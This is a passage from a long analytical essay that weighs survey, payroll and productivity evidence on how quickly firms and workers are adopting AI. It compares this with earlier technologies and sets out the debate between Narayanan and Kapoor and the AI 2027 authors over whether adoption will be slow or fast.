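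The headlines overstated the decline among large firms. These firms provide only about 2% of the answers, or about 440 per round, so a single reading has a sampling error of about plus or minus three points. Averaging six rounds, as Apollo's chart did, reduces the error to a little over one point. A fall of two points from the highest reading could be real, but it's weak evidence that the trend has reversed. Use among firms of all sizes was still growing, although growth slowed in spring 2025. Allen calculates that use rose by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025.

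On 17 November 2025 the Bureau broadened the question from AI use in producing goods or services to use in "any of its business functions". The share of firms that said yes went from about 10% to about 18%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The figure rose by 159% for manufacturers and by 47% for professional services firms. The difference is plausible because a factory that uses a chatbot for its marketing isn't using AI to produce goods, whereas a consultancy that uses one to write a report is using AI to produce its service. None of this jump is evidence of growth, and joining the two series into one line would falsely show a boom in adoption.

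Use kept rising under the new wording. It moved between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, ending at 19.8%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). All of the statistically significant growth in those months came from firms with 20 or more employees. The software developer Simon Willison updated Apollo's chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026). His six-round averages show use at firms with at least 250 employees rising from about 30% in February to 40.7% in early October, when use at firms with one to four employees, the smallest group, had reached 23.3%.

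The second rewording came from an executive order, not from a concern about measurement. The order, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Since 19 October the Bureau has asked whether a business uses "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the government formerly called it AI. It also replaced technical examples, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with ones that include marketing, coding and forecasting. Managers may recognise the new examples more easily, which could raise the number of yes answers even if the new name confuses people.

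IBTimes UK reports the first results, for 19 October to 1 November:

| Answer | Previous round ("AI") | First round ("Super Intelligence") |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

The share of firms that said yes hardly moved, while several percent of firms seem to have switched from "no" to "do not know". Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose slightly, from 27.2% to 28.1%. One survey round is not enough to tell whether the new name caused the confusion, and the Bureau has not explained it. The change is awkwardly timed because the previous wording had been in use for only eleven months.

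### What a curve through these figures would predict

A forecaster could extrapolate from those eleven months by assuming that adoption follows the logistic curve and that every firm will eventually use AI, so that the ceiling K is 100%. Under these assumptions, the natural logarithm of the odds of adoption (the share of users divided by the share of non-users) rises by b each year.

- Take 17% as the share in early December 2025, the bottom of the Census Bureau's range for that winter and spring. The odds are 0.17/0.83, or 0.205, and their logarithm is -1.59.
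- In early October 2026 the share was 24.6%. The odds are 0.246/0.754, or 0.326, and their logarithm is -1.12.
- The logarithm rose by 0.47 in ten months, or 0.83 of a year, so b is about 0.56.

With b at 0.56, the rise from 10% to 90% would take about eight years (4.39 / 0.56), compared with about 31 for electric motors in factories. Adoption would pass 90% around the end of 2032. The original wording gives almost the same b, which mildly supports the estimate of the recent pace. Under that wording, the share rose 3.9 points in the year to September 2025, from about 5.7% to 9.6%.

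It does little for the forecast, which changes a lot with small changes in the assumptions:

| Starting share | Ceiling | b per year | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 100% | 0.56 | 8 |
| 18% | 100% | 0.48 | 9 |
| 17% | 50% | 0.76 | 6 |
| 17% | 30% | 1.50 | 3 |

Allen's average for the end of 2025 was 18%, which is at least as defensible a starting share as 17%, and that one-point difference adds more than a year. The ceiling matters far more. If only 30% of firms will ever have a use for AI, adoption is already four-fifths complete and about to level off. In early May, the curve with the 30% ceiling would have been at 21.3% and the one with the 100% ceiling at 20.5%. The Bureau's reading that month was 19.8%, which is closer to the curve with the higher ceiling, but the 0.8-point difference between the curves is too small to base a long-term forecast on. The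 calculation also assumes that AI products will keep improving at the same rate as they have so far, and that what counts as "use" in 2032 will resemble what counts now.

### What the money shows

Revenue is a useful check on the surveys because purchases are harder to exaggerate than survey answers. In late 2025 Mint put revenue from AI at about $50 billion a year. It compared this with JPMorgan Chase's estimate that AI would have to bring in around $650 billion a year to justify the technology companies' planned spending on infrastructure.

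Press reports on OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, usually give annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, this figure is much larger than the past year's actual revenue, and it will prove accurate only if customers keep spending. Some of the figures come from the companies and others from unnamed people who have seen the accounts, and neither kind is as reliable as an audited result.

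Even audited revenue figures would not measure adoption. A software company that runs AI agents all day can spend as much as thousands of people with ordinary subscriptions, so revenue can rise sharply while the number of customers barely changes. People who use a free chatbot add nothing to revenue. The Federal Reserve's investment figures are an even weaker guide to present use. They show that OpenAI raised $58 billion and Anthropic $44 billion between 2023 and 2025, but investors were paying for the customers they expect these companies to have.

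### Differences between countries

Yotzov and colleagues' survey is useful for comparing countries because the teams coordinated their work. It found that 78% of firms in the United States used AI, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia, according to *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), an article on the Japanese technology site @IT. A later round added Canada, Mexico and South Africa. Stanford's monitor reports that American firms led in that round too, Mexican and South African firms came last, and executives expected the gaps to narrow.

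Differences between surveys can be as large as differences between countries. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, by Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, uses a British Chambers of Commerce survey of small and medium-sized firms from early 2026. Just over half of those firms used AI, up from about a third in 2025. That is well below the 71% that executives reported for Britain at about the same time, partly because the Chambers' survey leaves out large firms. The gap is about as wide as the one between the United States and Australia.

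The widest survey of individuals, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) with Google and the polling company Ipsos, covered nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries. In most OECD and G20 countries, between 60% and 75% of adults use generative AI at least occasionally, but fewer than 10% use it for work every day, according to Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026).

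The accounting firm PwC got a very different result when it surveyed 49,364 workers across 48 countries and regions. Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026) reports that 22% of them used AI daily at work, rising to 36% in Brazil. The OECD's percentage includes adults without jobs, which must explain some of the difference but probably not all of it.

Official figures for Europe are lower. According to Eurostat data reported by 24 Chasa, about 15% of people in the European Union used AI at work in 2025, and 8.4% did in Bulgaria. Bick and colleagues' figures for the United States that year ranged from 33% to 41%. But they counted only workers, while Eurostat appears to have counted the whole population, which would make the true gap smaller than it looks.

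A country's income does not always predict how many of its firms use AI. Nairametrics, a Nigerian business publication, cites World Bank estimates that AI use among Nigeria's formal businesses rose from under 5% in 2022 to about 40% in 2025, the same level as in the United States. These estimates leave out the unregistered traders and workshops that employ a large part of the population. They also don't show whether Nigerian firms use AI as heavily as American ones, and Comin and Mestieri found poor countries falling behind in how heavily they use technology.

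### Which figures each side uses

Mint's article is a fair sample of the evidence for slow adoption in late 2025. It cited the dip at large firms and Hartley's falling numbers. It also reported that adoption in Ramp's data had levelled off after reaching 40%, and that daily use at work in Bick and colleagues' survey had risen only from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% in August 2025.

Most of this evidence now looks weaker. Ramp's figure has since risen from 40% to 55.9%. The finding that daily use was flat depended on the months Mint compared. Allen used the same survey and found that daily use rose by 2.9 points, to 12%, between November 2024 and November 2025. The Census figures that Mint quoted came from a narrow question, and the broader one produced a figure almost twice as high.

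Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful case in their 2025 essay. They don't dispute that people took up generative AI faster than they took up PCs, but they object that the comparison ignores hours of use and the higher cost of a PC. Both objections are sound. A household in 1984 had to buy an expensive computer to count as an adopter, while a chatbot user only has to open a web page.

Those who expect fast diffusion tend to quote the comparison with the PC, as Esposito and Zhang do, or surveys like McKinsey's. The trend supports them, since nearly every survey with more than one round shows growth, whatever level of use it reports. Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs* excerpts regional US surveys in which more than 60% of service firms used AI in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier, as did about half of manufacturers, up from 26%.

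They tend to leave out how many firms still don't use AI. In early October 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT came out, two thirds of American employers told the Census Bureau that they had not used AI in the previous two weeks.

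## How intensively is AI used, and what has it done to output and jobs?

The number of adopters is a poor guide to economic effect because it doesn't show how much each of them uses AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the executives they surveyed used AI themselves in a typical week, but average use was only about an hour and a half. Some 28% did not use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer. About 3,000 American employees who answered the same questions averaged 1.8 hours, which is less than 5% of a forty-hour week.

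Bick, Blandin, Deming and Tyler Schumacher call American adoption "widespread but shallow" in their working paper for Equitable Growth. They showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they regularly used generative AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use it for their job. But the highest usage rate for any single task is 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. AI use also varies widely among people who do the same task. Differences between tasks explain only 11% of the variation in AI use, while adding differences between individuals raises this to 44%.

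### From hours to output

A rough estimate of AI's effect on productivity needs two numbers:

productivity gain = share of working hours assisted by AI × share of time saved in those hours

Suppose an accountant works 40 hours and spends four of them using AI, on work that would have taken five hours without it. AI assists 10% of her hours and saves time equal to 25% of those assisted hours. She therefore does 41 hours' work in 40, which makes her 2.5% more productive.

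Narayanan and Kapoor used this reasoning to play down the early adoption figures. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saves 25% of the time in the hours it assists.

Later surveys gave higher figures. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), an article for the St. Louis Fed, estimated that AI assisted between 1.3% and 5.4% of all working hours in November 2024. Users reported saving 5.4% of their own hours, from which the article estimated a 1.1% rise in productivity for the whole workforce. The latest figures, from the same survey, appear in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* By the second quarter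 of 2026, AI assisted 6.3% of all working hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of all working hours, which works out to a saving of about 35% per assisted hour.

| Data | Hours assisted | Time saved in those hours | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024 | 0.5–3.5% | 25% | 0.125–0.875% |
| Bick and colleagues, start of series | 4.1% | 39% | 1.6% |
| Bick and colleagues, mid-2026 | 6.3% | 35% | 2.2% |

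Growth is best measured from the second row to the third, because Bick and his co-authors changed their questions about time after August 2024. Between those two rows, the share of hours assisted rose by about half, while the time saved per assisted hour fell slightly.

The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are using AI more, but most of the increase in assisted hours seems to have come from new users. The share of workers who had used AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2% over roughly the same period, an increase of 39%, which leaves a rise of only about a tenth in assisted hours per user. Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher report that weekly hours among people who use AI for work have been flat since November 2024.

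The estimate of time saved is the weaker of the two inputs because it depends on people's guesses. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming ask users how many additional hours they would have needed without AI. The answer options range from less than one hour to more than four, so workers whom AI slowed down cannot report it. The question also misses time that other people lose. If a manager produces a report in half the time and a colleague spends the afternoon correcting it, only the manager's saving enters the data.

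Experiments provide a partial check on the 35% saving. In *AI and jobs*, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research up to September 2025 and found productivity gains of about 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments. The 35% saving is above the field range, but it could still be right because workers are free to use AI only where it helps them most. However, more than 70% of the experiments tested simple, well-defined tasks, where AI probably helps most anyway. If the true figure is within the field range, AI's assistance with 6.3% of hours is worth 0.9% to 1.9%.

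Even an accurate figure for time saved would not be a direct measure of extra output. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, from the Substack newsletter aleximas, points out that the parts of a job AI does not speed up limit how much faster the whole job gets done. A programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for colleagues to review it. If writing code takes 30% of her week, doubling her speed frees 15% of it, and the benefit will be smaller if the extra code lengthens the queue for review.

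### What executives and payrolls record

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries about what AI had done to their firms over the previous three years. About 89% reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee, and more than 90% reported none on employment. The average effect was a productivity gain of 0.29% and essentially no change in jobs.

American workers reported in the last quarter of 2025 that AI was saving 2.0% of all working hours, which implies a gain seven or eight times as large as American executives reported. Part of the gap may come from how Yotzov and colleagues turned executives' answers into numbers. Executives chose between five categories, and the researchers counted a small positive effect as 2.5% and "no impact" as zero. An executive whose firm had gained 1% might well have chosen "no impact". If every firm in that category had gained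 1%, the average would be about 1.2% instead of 0.29%. The rest of the gap could be time that workers saved without increasing sales, or time they only thought they had saved.

The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they forecast that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, though 60% of them expect no effect on productivity. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.3%. Executives in these panels have a good record of forecasting their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead, but this forecast covers three years and a technology they have little experience of. Even if the overall average is right, AI would add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth.

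Surveys of opinion can be wrong in either direction, so records of pay and hours are valuable. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked such records in Denmark to a survey of AI use. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered the survey, which covered eleven occupations in which chatbots should have early effects, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers. The paper compared changes in pay and hours after ChatGPT's release between chatbot users and similar non-users.

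They found no difference, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2% by December 2024. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains. Hiring, job cuts and total wages changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at other workplaces.

Work changed in other ways. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided their own versions and trained people to use them, 28% of workers used one daily, compared with 7% at workplaces that did none of this. About 17% of users at workplaces with active AI policies had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than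 other workers', but there were too few of them to raise the average.

This is strong evidence against a large early effect on pay, but much weaker evidence about output. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) reported average time savings of 3% and little pass-through to wages. If a third of that gain reached workers' pay, earnings would rise by 1%, too little for the newer estimates to rule out. Humlum and Vestergaard could not examine firms' revenues because their financial data ended in 2022. Their records of pay and hours stop at the end of 2024, so they cover chatbots but very little of the work people have since begun to hand to AI agents.

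### Are young workers losing jobs to AI?

The best-known evidence of an effect on jobs comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from the payroll company ADP up to June 2026 to follow a fixed group of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. They find no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at these firms has grown by about 6% overall since November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

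Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers. Young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three, which produces the 19% gap (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half of the gap therefore reflects growth in the less exposed occupations. The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025, by the same measure, and comes mostly from firms hiring fewer young people.

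Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to show that AI caused this. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when the researchers control for the education an occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs.

Remote work may also explain why firms are hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI. These jobs are largely done on a computer, so many of them can be done from home. Firms whose staff work remotely may find it hard to train beginners, or may decide to move the work to a cheaper country. Either would reduce the hiring of young people even if AI had no effect.

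To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for remote work, using data by occupation from the researchers Lambert and Schindler, and the gap remained. They also argue that remote work would not explain why the fall is concentrated among the young, or in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks. The argument about age is weak, because beginners lose most when they have no colleagues nearby to learn from. The argument about automation is stronger, because it is hard to see why working from home would hurt jobs that AI automates but spare those in which it assists people.

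Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study is a more serious challenge. It found a similar decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots were not responsible for it. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect the firms that use it to cut back most. The two studies can be reconciled. Firms that have yet to adopt AI may hire less because they expect to need fewer juniors, and the American gap has kept widening since the Danish data ended. Still, anyone who attributes the whole 19% to AI has to explain the Danish result. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the early findings on demand for labour "collectively inconclusive", which seems fair.

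### The productivity J-curve

AI's weak effects so far don't rule out stronger ones later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have argued that official statistics first understate and later overstate what a general-purpose technology does for productivity, a pattern they call the productivity J-curve because the line dips before it climbs. Syverson (2026) explains how it could apply to AI.

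To get much out of AI, a firm has to train people, redesign its procedures and reorganise who does what. This work is an investment, because it costs money now and pays off later, but accountants rarely treat it as one. If a firm pays ten people to put up an office building, the building counts as output. If it pays them to redesign the claims department, their wages count as a cost but the new design does not count as output, so measured productivity falls. Later the new design helps the firm produce more, but nobody counts it as an input because nobody recorded it as an asset, so the firm looks more productive than it is.

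A hypothetical firm has 100 employees, who each make one unit a year. One year it assigns ten of them to redesign its work. The ten then return to production, and the 100 employees make 105 units. The new design contributes as much as three extra workers would.

| Stage | Measured output ÷ inputs | Measured productivity | True output ÷ inputs | True productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 ÷ 100 | 1.00 | 100 ÷ 100 | 1.00 |
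| During the redesign | 90 ÷ 100 | 0.90 | 100 ÷ 100 | 1.00 |
| Afterwards | 105 ÷ 100 | 1.05 | 105 ÷ 103 | 1.02 |

True productivity rises by 2% and never falls. The statistics show a 10% slump, and then a jump of about 17% from the bottom.

Syverson says that for other technologies the understatement could last well beyond a decade and add up to a double-digit percentage. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that the Danish evidence resembles the early part of such a curve. Employers are paying for training, integration and oversight, but pay and hours have changed little. The historical model is electrification, which factories took a long time to reorganise around.

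But according to Syverson, American output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. He doubts that AI started the acceleration, because it began when investment in AI was still small (and some months before ChatGPT came out). He thinks AI may be contributing by now, though.

Workers' reports of time saved suggest how large that contribution could be. The share of hours they reported saving rose from 1.6% to 2.2% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. If all of the additional time saved had gone into extra output, AI would account for about a quarter of a year's productivity growth. That is probably too high, given what executives report. Still, it shows that even shallow use could matter for the national figures if the savings are real and firms use them.

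Syverson also tested whether productivity had accelerated more in the sectors that use AI most. It had, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. Excluding retail, where productivity rose sharply with little use of AI, makes the correlation more than twice as strong. Syverson rightly warns against reading much into that, because with so few sectors, dropping one that doesn't fit the pattern can change the result substantially.

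### A delayed gain or no gain?

Defenders of AI can use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing number. If measured productivity can lag for more than ten years, weak productivity growth in 2030 would not refute the J-curve. Esposito and Zhang face the same problem with jobs. Up to the first quarter of 2026, they found no relationship between an industry's exposure to language models and the rate at which its workplaces created or cut jobs. Their model predicts this when AI spreads gradually. An efficiency gain that would cut paid hours by 4.6% if it arrived all at once cuts them by only a quarter of a percent if it arrives over seven years. The researchers acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect.

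The present figures are therefore consistent with both slow and fast diffusion. Those who expect slow diffusion would expect what executives now report, with nine in ten seeing no effect three years after ChatGPT. Those who expect fast diffusion can reply that their forecasts are about future systems, not today's. *AI 2027* did not predict a large effect on the economy by now. They can also point to the growth in assisted hours and to the young workers in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data.

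The J-curve supports predictions of rapid change less than it seems to. It gives a reason to expect a large eventual gain, but only after firms spend years on costly reorganisation. For AI to transform the economy by the early 2030s, that reorganisation would have to be quick, or AI systems would have to produce the gain without it.

If productivity gains from AI are delayed, there should be signs of them before they reach the productivity statistics. One sign would be investment, because firms in the dip of a J-curve must have staff spending a good deal of time on retraining and redesign. The Danish workplaces show some of this. But Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that traditional companies often changed little about how they were organised, even when individual workers became more productive. A firm that buys subscriptions and changes nothing else is not making an investment that could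 raise its productivity later.

If the gain from AI is delayed, firms that reorganised around it early should come out of the dip first and pull ahead of similar firms that did not, while the national average is still flat. If the early and heavy users of 2024 look no different from their competitors by 2028, the case for a delayed gain will be much weaker. Comparisons will need care, because Yotzov and colleagues found that firms that use AI tend to be larger and more productive anyway.

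Gains from AI might appear first in new businesses, which have no old procedures to replace. Esposito and Zhang cite studies that find 10 to 20% more business formation in industries where AI can help with the work of starting a company. Many of these studies count applications and registrations, but plenty of registered companies never hire anyone, so more payroll jobs at young firms would be better evidence.

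Hours of use are probably the earliest indicator of the speed of the change. At the recent pace, AI would take another thirteen to fifteen years to assist a quarter of American working hours. Reaching that level by 2029 would be hard to reconcile with slow diffusion, especially if weekly hours per user, which have so far been flat, began to rise. Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher have some evidence that they might. People who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users in the same occupation, although those who started early may simply be keener.

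Forecasts of slow gains from AI can also be tested. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI's contribution to annual productivity growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032, and that GDP will be 1.5% higher by 2035. Workers' reported time savings are already growing by more than twice that peak each year. Either much of the saving never becomes output, or the projection is too low. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their survey twice a year, which should help show which is true. If workers keep reporting larger savings while nine in ten executives still see no effect, the savings are probably not reaching output.

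National productivity growth will take a long time to show which of the two views is right. Growth of 2 to 3% a year would fit either view, since the computer boom of 1995 to 2004 brought nearly 3% a year without AI. Several years at 5% or more would be unprecedented and would favour the fast view. A return to 1.5% while AI-assisted hours keep rising would favour the slow view, though believers in the J-curve could still argue that the gains will come later.

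## Will AI spread faster than earlier technologies did?

Productivity statistics will not settle this question soon, so the dispute is largely about what slowed earlier technologies down and whether it will slow AI down too. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a series of delays, from building a product to reorganising the firm that buys it, and argue that better AI methods do not remove these delays.

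*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. The reply's main writer, Scott Alexander, is a blogger and doctor who also worked on the scenario. He expects AI to start repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems would make today's obstacles irrelevant. He also argues that these obstacles are already weaker than they look.

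### Products have to be built and made reliable

Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in computing as a ladder, where each higher rung reduces the effort a programmer needs to get a computer to do something new. Machine learning replaced hand-written rules with examples, and large language models made it almost trivial to build a translation app. At the top, nobody would have to build applications.

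They think this picture misleads people about tasks that are hard to simulate and in which errors have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced data to improve the software further. But that took over two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round.

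Reliability is also harder to achieve on longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices its own mistakes, it will complete a 50-step task without error about 61% of the time (0.99^50). At 99.9% per step, the figure is 95%. An agent can therefore seem nearly ready in a demonstration but still need a tenfold cut in errors before it can work unsupervised.

Alexander replies that chatbots skip most of the product stage. A hospital had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire specialists and train its doctors to install a sepsis predictor, whereas a doctor can use a chatbot by opening a browser. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this matches what he sees among colleagues, who often type in a treatment plan and ask what they have missed.

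This is a good answer to the claim that useful products take a long time to build, but a weaker one to concerns about reliability, because a doctor can ignore the chatbot's advice. If the hospital wanted the system to act without the doctor, reliability would again be a problem. In their Asterisk essay, both teams wrote that at the end of 2029 they would not be very surprised if AI still could not dependably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. The *AI 2027* team thought developers would plausibly fix such failures within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer.

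Progress since then has been quick by one measure, the length of task a model can complete. The research organisation METR estimates this by the time a skilled person would need for the same task. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports that Anthropic's models could manage tasks of a little under an hour in early 2025 and of more than a working day by June 2026. But METR's headline figure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That success rate may be good enough for a programmer who can test the result and try again, but it would be useless for a payroll department.

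### Organisations have to be redesigned

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people need time to change their habits and learn what can go wrong with a new tool, and that organisations need longer, as they did with electric motors.

Alexander thinks AI needs less redesign than a motor did because it resembles a person in some ways. A lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal, and a politician as he would an aide. Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger version of this argument, in which highly capable systems adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems. For example, an agent that needed data from two incompatible databases could write the software to connect them.

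The comparison with a hired worker depends on how much of the job AI can do. A new bookkeeper fits into a firm because she can do the whole job, including noticing an odd invoice and finding the colleague who can explain it. If an AI system can do only 60% of her job, somebody has to redesign the job around the other 40%. The comparison is therefore strongest for systems nobody has built yet. In their joint essay in Asterisk, both teams come close to this view, since they expect gradual adoption until strong AGI exists. Strong AGI would by definition be at least as good as people at learning new tasks, so firms would have to redesign much less to use it.

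Software engineering is the best current test, because AI is most advanced there. Narayanan told Mounk in 2026 that AI already wrote most code, yet the number of employed software engineers was still growing. He divides the work roughly into thirds: deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes checking, installing and maintaining it. AI has reduced the time spent writing code, and the other two parts have expanded to fill it. Mounk objected that agents might learn to do those parts too within three to ten years, and that new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start. Narayanan thinks deciding what to build and delivering it need a person accountable for the result.

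Mounk's point about new companies is strong, but those companies would still have to win customers. A bank buying software from a firm with no engineers will want to know whom to call when the software breaks.

### Safety and regulation slow the riskiest uses

Narayanan and Kapoor draw on a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked factors. None used transformers, the design behind today's language models. They attribute this mainly to safety. Complex models fail in ways that testing does not reveal, as Epic's sepsis tool did, and regulators often require evidence that such failures will not happen.

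Alexander objects that they looked only at the most cautious organisations, whereas the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. His example is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which began calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. Its owners briefly took it down, and millions of people went back to asking it questions once it was restored. He also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

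Aggressive adopters set the pace in some industries but not in others. An advertising agency that uses AI recklessly can undercut its competitors and force them to follow, but a hospital that does the same will probably lose its licence before it takes many patients from other hospitals. Grok's owners could restore it so quickly partly because its errors did them little harm, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between uses with serious consequences and uses without.

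Still, Alexander's example of doctors is evidence against the slow view. Medicine is heavily regulated, yet individual doctors began using AI without needing approval from a regulator or purchasing committee. This kind of use has limited economic effects, though. If a doctor consults a chatbot and signs the prescription herself, the patient may get better care, but the hospital still needs as many doctors. Regulation makes it much harder for AI to replace doctors than to advise them.

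### Know-how is unwritten and local

Much of what people in an organisation know is not written down. An experienced supermarket buyer knows which supplier exaggerates and which one delivers late in August. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI developers therefore have to learn by trial and error in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Privacy rules and trade secrets limit how much of this learning they can reuse elsewhere. Acquiring new knowledge is even slower when it requires experiments on people, such as drug trials or changes in economic policy, because societies will not allow developers to run them on a vast scale.

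Alexander thinks all this assumes that AI will always need far more examples than people do. A teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours, so self-driving cars took decades because AI learned inefficiently, not because there is so much to know about driving. He sees no reason why AI should stay that inefficient, or why it couldn't become a more efficient learner than people are. A more efficient AI could also learn from the hundreds of millions of conversations ChatGPT has each day.

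In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks, and from January 2027 it updates its model every day with new training data. If systems like this worked inside ordinary firms, what one copy learned could in principle be available to every other copy by the next morning, which is impossible for a human workforce.

Alexander is right that learning efficiency is not fixed, but that does not mean it will improve soon. Even if it did, two of the obstacles would remain. A supermarket will not want its competitors' AI system to know what its own has learned about suppliers, so the most valuable local knowledge is the least likely to be shared. And a more capable AI system would not shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for two years.

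### Cost

Cost looks like the smallest obstacle to AI adoption, because a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. In 2019 OpenAI trained its model GPT-2 for 168 hours on 32 chips. The Hindustan Times reports that in 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of similar ability in three hours on eight chips. The chip-hours required fell from 5,376 to 24, a factor of more than 200, although newer chips account for some of the drop. Such gains also help developers lower the price of using a model, which they usually set per token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word.

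A business cares about the price of a completed task, however, and that can fall much more slowly than the price per token. A simple formula shows why:

cost per completed task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose each attempt uses $2 of tokens, an employee spends $10 worth of time checking the result, and 60% of attempts succeed. A completed task then costs $20. If tokens become 90% cheaper, the cost falls only to $17. If the success rate rises to 95% instead, the cost falls to about $12.60. Agents may use more tokens per task as they take on longer work, which can cancel out a lower price per token.

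Token prices can therefore fall while AI bills rise. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, also points out in the same article that developers have to divide their data centres between paying customers, training and research. Heavy demand from customers leaves less capacity for the research that would improve AI.

### The fast case starts in the laboratories

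The people who forecast the fastest change do not claim that ordinary firms will adopt AI quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulation and the time it takes to build a factory. The AI 2027 scenario is fast because AI research runs far ahead of the rest of the economy.

In the scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027. This system does the job of OpenBrain's best programmer faster, and is cheap enough for the company to run many copies. OpenBrain then develops a superhuman AI researcher in August and, in December, a superintelligence that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Its AI systems make its research into algorithms ten times as fast by June and about fifty times as fast by September.

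Adoption outside OpenBrain is slower. In late 2026 the Defense Department starts buying more from the company, but bureaucracy delays its use of the technology. The public does not get a model that can do most remote office work until July 2027. Hiring of new programmers then nearly stops, while demand for consultants who help businesses integrate AI is higher than ever, because even in this story most firms need outside help to adopt it.

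Alexander says his thesis depends mainly on adoption by the AI laboratories, the government and the military. He expects a laboratory with superintelligence to use it against the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. He concedes that industrial uses face more barriers, especially where they require robots and refitted factories.

This makes the fast case hard to test with adoption surveys. It depends on whether self-improvement works as he expects, and would be little affected if two thirds of firms never opened a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because the main bottlenecks lie outside the laboratory and better technical design cannot remove them. They add that their whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

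### How AI companies use their own models

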